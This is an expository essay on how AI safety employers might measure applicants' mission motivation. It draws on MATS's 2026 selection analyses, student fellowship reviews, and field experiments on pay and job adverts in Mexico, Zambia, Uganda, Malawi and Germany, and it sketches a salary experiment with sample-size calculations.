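In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) tested whether measures like these can predict who will do well in a job. They worked with a lender that makes small loans. Their registered plan, *Finding the best employees* (2021), places the firm in Kyrgyzstan and lists questions and tasks on patience, risk, trust and altruism, as well as tests of personality and reasoning. In some of these measures, people earned money according to their choices, and in others they only described themselves. The researchers matched current staff's answers to the firm's records and trained an algorithm to predict which loan officers would earn a bonus in their first year.

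190 Research Blog's *Improving AI Hiring* reports that the algorithm was right 65.1% of the time with the firm's records alone. Adding the unpaid measures raised this to 69.7%, or 46 more correct predictions per 1,000 people. Unpaid measures could replace the paid ones, probably because both kinds measured much the same traits, so the algorithm gained little from having both. The researchers also matched staff answers to the records anonymously, so staff had little reason to misreport. Paying people for their choices improves the data mainly when they would otherwise lie or answer carelessly.

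Applicants had a reason to misreport, and some slanted their answers, for instance by describing themselves as less neurotic. The algorithm still predicted who would earn a bonus. It relied most on how cautious and patient applicants said they were, and on how confident they were in their answers to the reasoning test. An applicant can't easily guess whether a lender prefers cautious or bold loan officers, so she doesn't know which way to lie. In the Canadian experiment on faking, by contrast, students read a job advert before retaking the personality test, and their ranking changed.

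Unpaid questions about mission motivation would probably work much less well than the lender's questions about patience, because the answer a safety institute wants is obvious. The lender's algorithm also predicted bonuses rather than motives, and a loan officer can earn a bonus because she wants to help poor borrowers or because she wants the money. Even at this more modest task, the algorithm was only marginally better than the firm's managers. The people it selected were clearly more likely to earn a bonus only in a comparison that excluded everyone who had left before the firm awarded bonuses.

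### Using tasks on groups and on applicants

The most useful task for comparing groups is to have participants divide money between themselves, an AI safety organisation and an unrelated charity, because it is quick and separates concern about AI from general generosity. Researchers can add the dice task to measure honesty as well. They should run both tasks anonymously and report only averages. Flat-rate and unpaid work tasks are more like the job, but they need larger samples, and researchers have to vary who benefits from the work to interpret how much effort participants make.

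None of these tasks is accurate enough to reveal one applicant's motives, but an employer can still use a sample of the job to judge her conduct. Besides planting faults in a test model, the employer might include an early result that makes the model look safe, then see whether she reports a later result that contradicts it. Doing so would show that she can find and report an unwelcome result, at least when she knows that somebody is watching, though she might have done it out of concern, pride or a wish to be hired.

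## Reading motives from applications

Employers already ask applicants why they want the job, what they have done before and who can vouch for them. This evidence is easy to collect, and it covers everyone who applies, not only those who agree to a survey or a paid task. But applicants supply it to get the job, so it reveals motives only if someone who doesn't care about harm from AI would find it hard to submit the same evidence as someone who does.

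### What a motivated and a coached applicant would send

Suppose Farah and Greg apply for the same job evaluating AI models. Farah fears that a model will help someone attack a power grid. Greg wants a well-paid career in AI, and a friend in the field has told him what to write in his application.

Farah and Greg can both write a good statement of reasons. Farah might describe the test result that first alarmed her, but Greg's friend can supply a similar story. A ranking of risks is even easier to copy. The employer asks applicants to rank a list of dangers from AI by importance and compares each answer with its own. Greg can learn the expected order in an hour, while Farah might lose marks for putting attacks on infrastructure first.

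Past engagement takes longer to fake, though how much longer depends on the activity. Suppose 20% of applicants have strong mission motivation. If 60% of them and 50% of the others have taken a free course on AI safety, an applicant who lists one has a 23% chance of being strongly motivated, up only slightly from 20%. Now suppose 10% of the strongly motivated applicants have spent a year of evenings testing models unpaid, but only 1% of the others have. An applicant who lists that work has a 71% chance of being strongly motivated. But an employer that required such work would reject 90% of the strongly motivated applicants, probably including most of those with small children.

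A referee who has worked with Farah may have seen her repeat a dull test that nobody was going to check. Greg's referee can honestly praise his skill but has no similar example to give. References also depend on whom an applicant knows. In admissions to economics doctorates, letters were more informative when the writer had recommended several candidates rather than one. A newcomer to AI safety is unlikely to know anyone who writes many letters in the field.

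An interviewer can ask questions that Greg hasn't prepared for. She might ask which other jobs he has applied for, what he has turned down, and what would convince him that the employer's tests were useless. If he has also applied to three capabilities teams, that wouldn't prove that he doesn't care about safety, but it would be worth discussing. Interviews can also mislead, since Greg may be charming and Farah may be nervous.

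### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

The most detailed figures on whether such evidence predicts anything in AI safety concern MATS, a programme that trains new researchers under experienced mentors. MATS (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May, examines how the programme selected fellows for that summer and compares the results with earlier intakes. Its author evidently had application records and mentors' ratings, so they probably worked with MATS. The programme's call for applications (MATS, 2026) confirms that it runs from June to August and that selection may involve reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. The call doesn't give the number of applicants or offers, so those figures come only from the unsigned collection.

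About 2,200 people applied, and about 120 received offers. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications. For the largest track, experimental research, half of the combined score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. The roughly 600 highest scorers, and some others by exception, could then apply to "streams", research groups run by particular mentors. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted.

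In total, 189 people were ranked by at least one stream. The analysis mostly uses being ranked as its measure of success, though it did not guarantee an offer, because streams could rank more people than the programme had room for.

### The risk ranking and the cut-offs

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* says that MATS wants to know whether applicants are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". One of its measures scored applicants' rankings of AI risks from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference ranking. This score had an AUC of 0.646 (95% interval 0.607 to 0.688) for predicting whether a stream would rank the applicant, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

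The next table divides the applicants into fifths by this score. The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Fifth | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream | People ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

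If MATS had rejected the lowest fifth of applicants on this score alone, it would have had 449 fewer applications to read and would have lost 17 (9%) of the 188 people whom streams later ranked. The share of ranked people among the remaining applicants would have risen only from 8.5% to 9.8%. If it had kept only the highest fifth, it would have lost 124 (66%) of the 188, and streams would still not have ranked 85% of the people it kept. MATS calls the question a cheap and effective screen, which is fair if the cut-off is low and the aim is to save reading time.

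Past engagement did much worse. MATS counted how many kinds of earlier involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, each applicant had ticked. The count had an AUC of 0.525, which is hardly better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because a short course and a year of research could each add one to the count. Length of involvement had an AUC of 0.597, but only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer. MATS recommends replacing the tick boxes with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed.

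MATS streams were more likely to rank applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but this could reflect training, contacts or ability as easily as concern about AI. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, MATS reports that streams ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the rest. The second group includes 412 applicants with no recorded referee, often because they had dropped out or failed early, and streams ranked only three of them. Excluding those 412 raises the second figure to 8.9%, which still leaves a large gap.

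Practice may also help. Streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* suggests three reasons: the weakest unsuccessful applicants don't try again, the others have had time to develop their thinking, and they know how to write a better application. Only the last is coaching, and the figures can't show how much each reason contributes.

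### Agreeing with the programme and caring about the result

The risk score measures what applicants believe, or what they think MATS believes, so it is no better at measuring motive than the surveys of beliefs about AI risk. An applicant who would give up half their salary to prevent AI-assisted fraud gets a low score if fraud is near the bottom of the reference ranking.

A stream's ranking of applicants doesn't measure motive either. Mentors choose people who they think will do good research on their projects. They may also prefer applicants who share their view of the risks, and the programme influences which views mentors hold by choosing the mentors. MATS said that when it picked mentors for an earlier intake, it wanted to rely on what experts in the field thought of each research direction. The reference ranking and the mentors' choices may therefore agree partly because both come from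 the same community.

A score can reach an AUC of 0.646 without having any link to motive. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants read the field's online forums and 500 don't, and 20% of each group care about harm from AI. The readers know the expected order of risks and get high scores, while the others get low ones. Mentors value the readers' knowledge and rank 66 of them, but only 20 of the rest. The score then predicts the mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.646, but its AUC for identifying people who care is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

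In the MATS figures, the risk score adds little to what the programme knew from its skills assessment. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, among applicants for experimental research who reached the last stage, the combined skills score alone had an AUC of 0.678. Adding the risk score raised this to 0.705, an increase that chance could explain. The figures can't show how close the real programme is to the example above.

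To find out whether the risk score is related to motive, a researcher would have to compare it with something that requires applicants to give up money or make an effort. For example, after MATS had made its offers, an outside university could invite all 2,200 applicants to divide money between themselves, an AI safety organisation and an unrelated charity. If people with high risk scores gave no more to AI safety than people with low ones, the score would be a test of knowledge rather than motive.

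Employers should hesitate to select for agreement when filling evaluation and oversight roles, even if they could measure it perfectly. If everyone on a testing team ranks the risks in the same order, nobody has much reason to look hard for the ones ranked last.

### Mentors' ratings of mission alignment

Mentors see fellows at work for months, so their opinion might be a better guide to motive than anything in the application. MATS asks them to rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four ratings were correlated. In each of four intakes of 76 to 106 fellows, a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variance in the ratings.

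If the four ratings were unrelated, the largest factor would explain only a little over 25% of the variance. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, the largest factor explains (1 + 3r)/4 of it. A share of 60% implies a correlation of about 0.47, and 69% implies about 0.59. Mentors distinguished the four qualities to some extent, but a fellow with a high rating for skill usually got a high rating for mission alignment too.

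MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone influences every judgement about them. A mentor who is delighted with a fellow's experiments may assume that the fellow cares deeply about the cause. Alternatively, skilled researchers may care more, or people who care may work harder and become more skilled. A programme could separate these explanations by having one person rate the research without meeting the fellow and another rate mission alignment without seeing the research.

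The ratings may not be a very good measure of research quality either. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports only weak correlations between them and the separate grades that MATS gave fellows' research plans (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for three successive intakes). But the grades may have been the poor measure, and the programme changed how it awarded them.

Applications also predicted the mentors' ratings only loosely. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explain less than 25% of the variance in those ratings, but its table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three intakes.

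The claim may still be roughly right, because such figures are inflated when a model uses many features to describe few people. For the intake with 34%, the analysis lists nine features for 67 fellows: a coding test score, level of education, three counts of skills and four reviewers' scores. Nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% of the variance on average. The standard correction lowers 34% to about 23%, 26% to about 12%, and 8% to roughly zero.

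For one of those four scores, human reviewers judged applicants' "AI safety motivation" from their applications. The other three covered independence, publications and technical work. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that the four scores together explained 16% of the variance in mentors' ratings in one intake and 18% in the next, but these totals don't show how much the motivation score contributed. Even a large contribution might only mean that the same people impressed both reviewers and mentors.

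### The applicants who never got in

All of these comparisons with mentors' ratings leave out the applicants MATS turned down. This causes range restriction, where a correlation is weaker because the study includes only people who passed an earlier filter. For example, height matters when teams choose professional basketball players, even though taller professionals don't earn noticeably more than shorter ones.

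Suppose an application score has a correlation of 0.5 with later commitment among everyone who applies. If the programme admits the top half by score, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.33. If it admits the top tenth, it falls to about 0.23. The correlation falls because the admitted group excludes people with low scores, even though the score is just as informative about applicants as a whole.

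Something similar happened to MATS's own skills score. Its AUC for predicting which applicants streams would rank was 0.82 among everyone who applied for experimental research and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The 0.68 probably understates the score's accuracy, but the 0.82 overstates it, because MATS had used the score to decide who reached the last stage, and streams could rank only those applicants.

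A filter can even create a negative correlation among the people it admits. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three intakes in which a coding test predicted who got into the programme, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. Among the fellows, however, test scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

The negative correlations at MATS may result from how fellows were selected, so they don't necessarily show that good programmers care less. For example, a programme might mark applicants out of 10 for coding and out of 10 for commitment, and admit everyone with a total of at least 12. A fellow with 4 for coding must then have at least 8 for commitment, while a fellow with 9 for coding may have only 3. Coding and commitment would be negatively correlated among the fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.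 The smallest of the three correlations could also be due to chance, since each comparison included only 57 to 71 fellows.

### Two student fellowships

Two effective altruism student groups have checked their own selection of fellows in a similar way. Their fellowships were short introductory discussion courses, not research jobs, but the organisers wanted to pick people who would stay involved, and staying involved reflects motive more closely than a mentor's opinion of someone's research does.

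The group at Yale interviewed applicants, scored them on several qualities and admitted about 15 to each intake. It later ranked the fellows in each intake by how involved they had become, from those who dropped out to those who went on to run the group. In four intakes in 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers withdrew their earlier advice that other groups be selective, and decided to admit everyone who met a basic standard.

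Several readers objected that the group had studied only the people it admitted. The organisers replied that in some terms they had turned away few of those they interviewed. Both points affect how to read the result, as does the small number of fellows. With 15 in each intake, the average correlation between interview scores and later involvement is about −0.05, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.25. A correlation of 0.5 among everyone interviewed would normally fall to about 0.33 if only the top half were admitted, which is outside that interval. A correlation of 0.3 would fall to about 0.19, well inside it. So the interviews at Yale were probably not a strong guide to later involvement, but they could have been a modest one.

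The group at the London School of Economics rejected about 60% of its applicants. Its total application score explained about 35% of the variance in fellows' overall performance, although the evidence for this was weak by the usual standard. The score predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions but not how involved they became, because high interview scores went with more involvement and high scores for written answers went with less.

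The interviews at LSE were group discussions much like those in the fellowship, so it makes sense that people who did well in one did well in the other. This favours work samples over essays for predicting performance. The results are less encouraging for measuring motives. Signs of altruism in the written answers were associated with more involvement, but signs of commitment were associated with less. With so few fellows, either result could be due to chance.

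Neither group could solve the problem just by following up the people it had rejected. A fellowship introduces people to new friends and ideas, so rejected applicants may become less involved even if they cared just as much at the start. Yale's organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could instead admit some of them by lottery, including people with middling scores. It could then see how well the scores predicted involvement among people who had all taken part in the fellowship.

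### Statements written with AI

In the discussion of the Yale results, one reader proposed making the application so long that only the keenest people would finish it. Others answered that capable people are often busy, and that those keen enough to finish would probably have become involved anyway. A long application is now an even weaker test of motivation, because an applicant can use a language model to produce three pages of thoughtful concern about AI in a minute.

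MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37% of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse had at least one answer flagged as AI-written. Pangram flagged 22% of the answers in which applicants explained their choice of top three risks. Streams ranked 5.1% of the people with a flagged explanation and 9.7% of those whose explanation seemed to be their own.

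This gap doesn't show that people who used AI cared less. They also had lower skills scores on average, so streams may have passed over them for other reasons. Some probably used AI to correct their English because it was their second language, and the program may have flagged some people who hadn't used AI at all. If MATS had rejected everyone with a flagged explanation, it would have lost about 22 (13%) of the 172 people in this comparison whom streams ranked.

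Readers can't reliably correct a detector's mistakes. In one experiment with personal statements, raters could tell whether a person or an AI had written them only 59% of the time, and they gave both kinds similar scores. Readers who suspect AI may hold it against the applicant even if no rule forbids it. In one selection process, about 60% of applicants relied on AI-written text in their essays, and human screeners tended to mark those applications down although the formal criteria did not mention AI.

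AI can also help people with harder exercises than a personal statement. Some MATS streams asked applicants to assess an imaginary research proposal. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 of the 393 people who took this test were flagged for misusing AI. They averaged 64 points, the same as applicants in the top grade. Streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top grade, so the flag evidently mattered to mentors. Nobody knows how many others used AI without being flagged.

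MATS's analysis recommends telling applicants clearly what use of AI the programme allows. That would be fairer than an unspoken penalty, though a strict ban would mainly restrain applicants honest enough to obey it. An employer can also ask for things that AI can't supply, such as work dated before the job was advertised, or the name of someone who saw the applicant do it. In an interview, the employer can ask Farah and Greg to explain one decision from that work and what they gave up to do it. Greg may have an answer ready for the first question, but he would have to invent answers to the follow-up questions on the spot.

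## Experiments that change the pay or the job advertisement

Suppose a testing institute raises its salaries, and a year later its staff score lower on mission motivation. The manager can't conclude that higher pay attracted the wrong people. News about AI may have changed, the interviewers may have chosen candidates differently, and some committed staff may have left for family reasons. Comparing the institute with one that pays better has the same problem, since the two also differ in fame, location and what they do with their results.

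An experiment avoids these problems by advertising the same job at the same time on two sets of terms and choosing at random who sees which. The researcher can randomise by person, for example by emailing different versions to different engineers, or by place if people are likely to tell each other what they were offered. She measures ability and motive when people apply, before the employer rejects anyone, and then follows the people it hires. If the two groups of applicants differ by more than chance can explain, the terms must be the reason. Economists have run such experiments mostly with civil servants and health workers in poorer countries, and the results are mixed.

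### A higher wage for Mexican civil servants

In 2011, the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. The agents would look for gaps in local public services and work with the local authorities to fill them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used the recruitment drive to study how a higher wage affects the applicant pool.

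The government advertised the job in 106 places, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The monthly wage was 5,000 pesos (about $500) in 65 of these places, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that tested reasoning and asked about personality and commitment to public service.

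Applicants who had seen the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and had earned 22% more in their last job. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation. So offering a wage one-third higher attracted more able applicants, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no evidence that it attracted less motivated ones.

The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on ability. Applicants answered the motivation questions in an exam that the government used for hiring, and those competing for the higher wage had more reason to exaggerate. Their scores could therefore have risen slightly even if their real motivation was slightly lower.

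The researchers then held a second lottery, this time for job offers, among applicants who had met a minimum IQ score. About 58% of those offered a job at the higher wage accepted, compared with 42.9% at the lower wage. The difference was greatest for unattractive postings. Every extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage and hardly at all at the higher one. The study did not track the agents after they started work, so it can't show whether the abler applicants performed better.

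### Career prospects for Zambian health workers

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay, and they did follow people into the job. In 2010, the Zambian government created the post of community health assistant and wanted two in each of 167 rural communities. Half of the 48 participating districts, chosen at random, received posters that presented the job as a first step towards becoming a nurse or clinical officer and included the phrase "boost your career". Posters in the other half read, "Want to serve your community?" Neither poster mentioned a salary, and everyone hired would earn the same.

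The 1,585 applicants who came to interviews answered questions about their ambitions, whether they expected to stay in the community, and how much its interests overlapped with their own. The researchers combined the last two answers into a score for prosociality, meaning concern for other people.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants aiming for a higher post | 25% | 19% |
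| Applicants' prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score of those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Prosociality of those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

Ashraf and colleagues describe the applicants who saw the career poster as less prosocial. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would matter if it were real, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The evidence for differences in exam scores and ambition is much stronger.

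The gap in prosociality disappeared among the people local panels chose. Ashraf and colleagues explain this with an argument similar to the one in the models of pay and selection, that able people have good alternatives and so apply only if they care about the work. The applicants with the best exam results were about equally prosocial whichever poster they had seen, and the panels strongly favoured good exam results. If the panels had chosen at random, the recruits from the career districts would probably have been slightly less prosocial than the others (2.46 against 2.54).

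All the recruits then trained together for a year and heard the same information about promotion. To check whether the two groups came to expect the same things from the job, the researchers asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming its benefits. Recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on career prospects both on arrival and once they were working, while the other recruits' share rose from 12% to 15%. Since both groups ended up with much the same expectations, any difference in their work should come from differences in who had applied and been chosen.

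Over 18 months, health workers recruited with the community poster made an average of 319 household visits, and those recruited with the career poster made 94 more. Births at health centres rose by 30% in the career-poster districts relative to the community-poster districts. About 21% of young children were underweight in the community-poster districts, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower in the career-poster districts, though this estimate is less certain than the one for visits.

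About 82% of both groups were still making visits after their first year, so the ambitious recruits did not seem to move on sooner. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied to train for a higher post.

The traits that the researchers measured, including exam scores, ambition and prosociality, explained only 44% of the difference in visits. The career poster evidently attracted people who were better at the job in ways that neither the exam nor the questionnaire recorded. An employer that compared only the applicants' scores would have underestimated how much the poster helped.

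### Advertised earnings in Uganda

BRAC, a large development organisation, recruits part-time community health promoters in Uganda from its women's microfinance groups. The promoters visit households, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell medicines and household goods for a small profit. Because their earnings vary greatly, Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could change what candidates expected to earn without changing the job.

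In J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, each village received one of three job leaflets at random. The leaflets advertised monthly earnings of at least 7,000 shillings (about $2), up to 30,000 shillings ($9) or up to 200,000 shillings ($59). After reading them, 4,863 women could apply for the job, and another 6,845 only answered questions about it.

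The leaflet with the highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports a 36% increase. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the high figure. Among people who only described the job, those who saw the high figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think that earning money came before improving the community's health, up from 40%.

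In the usual models, higher pay dilutes the applicant pool by adding people who don't care about the mission, but everyone who would have applied at the lower wage still applies. In Uganda, advertising higher pay discouraged some people who cared about the mission from applying. They seem to have taken the pay as a sign of what kind of job it was.

After two years, about 33% of the promoters recruited with the highest figure had quit, compared with about 19% of those recruited with the lowest. They had also carried out fewer checks on mothers before and after birth. Deserranno attributes such differences to social motivation, because the most socially motivated women stayed longer and performed better. But a woman who expected up to 200,000 shillings and earned a small fraction of it might quit however much she cared about her neighbours. Ashraf and colleagues cite the same 14-point gap as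 the effect of a bad surprise about earnings. In Zambia, the year of shared training aligned the two groups' expectations before the work began, but nothing similar happened in Uganda. The evidence on who applied is therefore more convincing than the evidence on how they worked.

BRAC acted on the results. It now tells candidates more about the voluntary side of the role and less about the money.

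### Why the three results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Who applied | Who was chosen | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | the wage, by a third | abler people, at least as motivated | chance, among those above an IQ threshold | not studied |
| Zambia | career prospects, with equal pay | abler people, perhaps less prosocial | abler and equally prosocial people | 29% more visits |
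| Uganda | expected earnings | more people, but fewer past volunteers | one candidate per vacancy | more resignations and fewer checks |

The size of the change probably explains part of the disagreement. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, whereas the highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 30 times the lowest. Applicants see a modest rise as better pay for the same job, but a figure many times higher can make them think the job itself is different.

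What candidates inferred from the pay also depended on what they already knew about the job. A Ugandan promoter both cares for people and sells them soap, so a woman who had barely heard of the role could easily take a high pay figure to mean that selling came first. The Mexican job was with a government programme to improve public services, so applicants had less need to guess its purpose from the wage. If this explanation is right, a high figure should no longer deter past volunteers once they have a full description of the work. A researcher could test this by giving some candidates the full description and others only the leaflet.

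The employers also differed in how much choice they had. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post. BRAC's recruiting officer had two or three applicants to choose from, so one caring woman's decision not to apply could change who got the job.

Finally, the researchers measured motive in different ways. Past volunteering is harder to fake than answers in a hiring exam. If the Mexican researchers had also counted past volunteers, they might have found that higher pay attracted less motivated applicants, an effect their questionnaire missed, or they might have confirmed that it did not.

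The slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, which cover work to control infectious disease, report that changing recruitment had little effect, although monitoring by the community and financial incentives both mattered.

An AI safety employer should expect a result closer to Mexico's if engineers already know what it does. A new, unknown institute is in BRAC's position. If it offers $400,000 with a two-line description, some engineers who worry about AI may suspect that it is a consultancy for the companies. It could reduce that risk by stating in the advert who receives its reports and what they can do with them. The comparison with Zambia is less certain because more than half of the people qualified for the health post were out of work or unpaid, while most AI engineers already have good jobs.

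### Changing only the wording

An employer with fixed salaries can still vary how it advertises them. In *Answering the call*, Robinson, Meyer and colleagues tested different messages advertising a tutoring job to American college students. Drawing attention to the pay increased applications by 196%. Messages about helping others, building a career or meeting people had no effect, although students named these as their main reasons for applying.

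The students may have cared about money but been reluctant to say so. But Robinson and colleagues also point out that students often assume interesting or helpful jobs pay badly. A student who already knew that tutoring helps children would have learned nothing from a message saying so, while the message about pay would have corrected her assumption. She might have wanted to tutor all along and applied once she knew she could afford to. The number of applications doesn't show which explanation is right, so a safety institute that copied the experiment would also need to measure applicants' motives.

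Elizabeth Linos reported a similar result for police officers in 2018. A police department in Tennessee sent residents postcards inviting them to apply, with randomly assigned messages. Messages about the challenge of the job or a long-term career roughly tripled the application rate, while a message about public service made no clear difference. Most people already think of police work as a public service, so the ineffective message again contained no new information.

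Of the workers in these experiments, applicants to a German semiconductor company are the most similar to AI engineers. *How to Attract Talent?* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long experiment with 105 of the company's adverts for technical jobs. Each advert ran for 30 days, ten with a sentence about career and salary growth, ten with a sentence about flexible working and ten with neither, in random order. For entry-level jobs, the career sentence raised applications by about 35% and the flexibility sentence by about 44%. Neither sentence had a clear effect on applications for jobs that required experience, perhaps because experienced engineers already knew what the company was like.

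The career sentence also attracted more graduates of highly ranked universities and more people whom managers invited to an interview. The evidence that the flexibility sentence attracted better applicants was weak. In a separate survey of 2,000 science and engineering students, the career sentence made readers expect better promotion prospects but less flexibility. A sentence about one attraction can therefore put off people who care about another, much as the high earnings figure put off volunteers in Uganda. Fuchs and colleagues did not test a message about the purpose of the work.

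An AI safety employer could easily use the same rotation. It would advertise a vacancy for ten days with a sentence about the mission, ten days with a sentence about pay and ten days with neither, and an outside researcher would survey everyone who applied. Because the adverts are all for the same vacancy, differences between jobs cannot distort the result. News of a major incident during one of the ten-day periods still could, so the employer would need to repeat the rotation for many vacancies.

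### Separating who comes from how hard they work

Pay can affect performance by changing who takes the job and how hard they work once they have it. An employer that offers one group higher pay than another and keeps the difference after hiring can't tell these two effects apart. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity*, separated them by randomising twice.

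In one experiment, researchers worked with a charity in Malawi that needed interviewers for a local census. The charity invited 440 young men who had recently finished secondary school, and 362 came. The men were randomly offered either an unpaid internship, with a reference and the possibility of a permanent job, or a temporary job, with a lump sum of about $21.50 and a bonus for extra interviews but no prospects. In each group, 74 men accepted and started training.

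After the training, the charity surprised a random half of each group by adding what the other group had been offered. This created four groups:

| Offer that attracted them | What they had while working | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Internship | career prospects only | 33 |
| Internship | career prospects and pay | 30 |
| Paid job | career prospects and pay | 35 |
| Paid job | pay only | 39 |

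The men in the two middle rows worked under the same terms and differed only in the offer that had attracted them. Those who came for the internship interviewed about 13% more households a day and made 29% fewer errors on their forms, so the career offer attracted better workers.

The first two rows compare men who had all accepted the internship. Adding pay roughly halved their error rate, but the estimated improvement is smaller after adjusting for personal characteristics. The last two rows compare men who had all come for the money. Adding career prospects did not clearly improve their interviewing, but supervisors rated their attitude higher. Kim and colleagues suspect that these men put their extra effort into getting on with the supervisors.

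An employer that ran only the ordinary experiment would have compared the first and last rows and found no clear difference in speed or accuracy. The internship attracted better workers, but the lack of pay lowered their performance, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The training results would also have been a misleading guide, because the men who had come for the paid job did better in the classroom. All 11 trainees who failed came from the internship group. Removing them could have made that group look better later, so Kim and colleagues also removed the 11 lowest scorers from the paid group, and their main results mostly held. Questionnaires on intrinsic and extrinsic motivation did not reveal the difference between the groups either. But the comparison that isolates selection rests on 65 men who worked for about 18 days, and it compares career prospects with pay, not high pay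 with low pay.

A testing institute could adapt the design to salaries. It couldn't promise people a high salary and then pay them a low one, so it would have three groups instead of four. In an invented example, each evaluator examines a model with ten planted faults:

| Salary advertised | Salary paid | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 6.0 |
| $200,000 | $310,000 | 6.5 |
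| $310,000 | $310,000 | 5.8 |

People in the first two groups answered the same advert, so the extra 0.5 faults in the second group are the effect of higher pay on effort. People in the last two groups receive the same pay, so the 0.7 fewer faults in the third group are the effect of the better-paid advert on who applied. Comparing only the first and third groups would show a small drop of 0.2 and hide both effects. The second group may also work harder for a while because the raise was a pleasant surprise, so the institute should repeat the test after a year.

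Few AI safety employers hire enough people to run these experiments on their hires. An institute with 15 evaluators in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about one standard deviation. Applicants are much easier to study because there are many more of them.

### One evaluation job at two salaries

An institute might want to know whether paying $310,000 instead of $200,000 would attract evaluators who care less about harm from AI. One salary should be below what many suitable people earn elsewhere and the other above it, because a raise from $310,000 to $330,000 might attract hardly anyone new. In the Mexican experiment, applicants had previously earned 4,276 pesos on average, which was between the two wages offered.

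The institute would email the same full job description to 40,000 engineers, offering half of them a lower salary and half a higher one. If 2% of those offered the lower salary and 3% of those offered the higher one applied, it would have 400 and 600 applicants respectively. Some engineers would discover both versions, because people in AI safety know each other and discuss vacancies online. Assigning everyone at the same university or company to the same version would reduce this problem, as assigning whole districts did in Zambia.

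An outside university should send each applicant a questionnaire on work motives straight away and keep the answers from the employer. This would avoid the weakness of the Mexican exam. The university could also give applicants the choice between keeping money and giving it to an AI safety organisation. The employer would measure ability with a work test, and the markers would not know which salary each applicant had seen.

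The number of applicants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is 0.2 standard deviations on the motivation scale. If 20% of the applicants at the lower salary have strong mission motivation, such a fall would leave about 15% at the higher salary. The rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group rounds up a more exact formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold:

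n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = 0.2, this comes to 392, or 393 without rounding the figures in the brackets. The study therefore needs 786 applicants who answer the questionnaire, or 1,310 applicants in total if only 60% answer.

Randomising by place raises the required sample size again, because applicants from the same university tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of applicants from each place and ρ is the share of the variation in motive that lies between places. With 20 applicants from each university and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 770 applicants from 39 universities.

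Even if a study with 393 people in each group found equal average scores, the institute could rule out a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, because the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.14 to 0.14.

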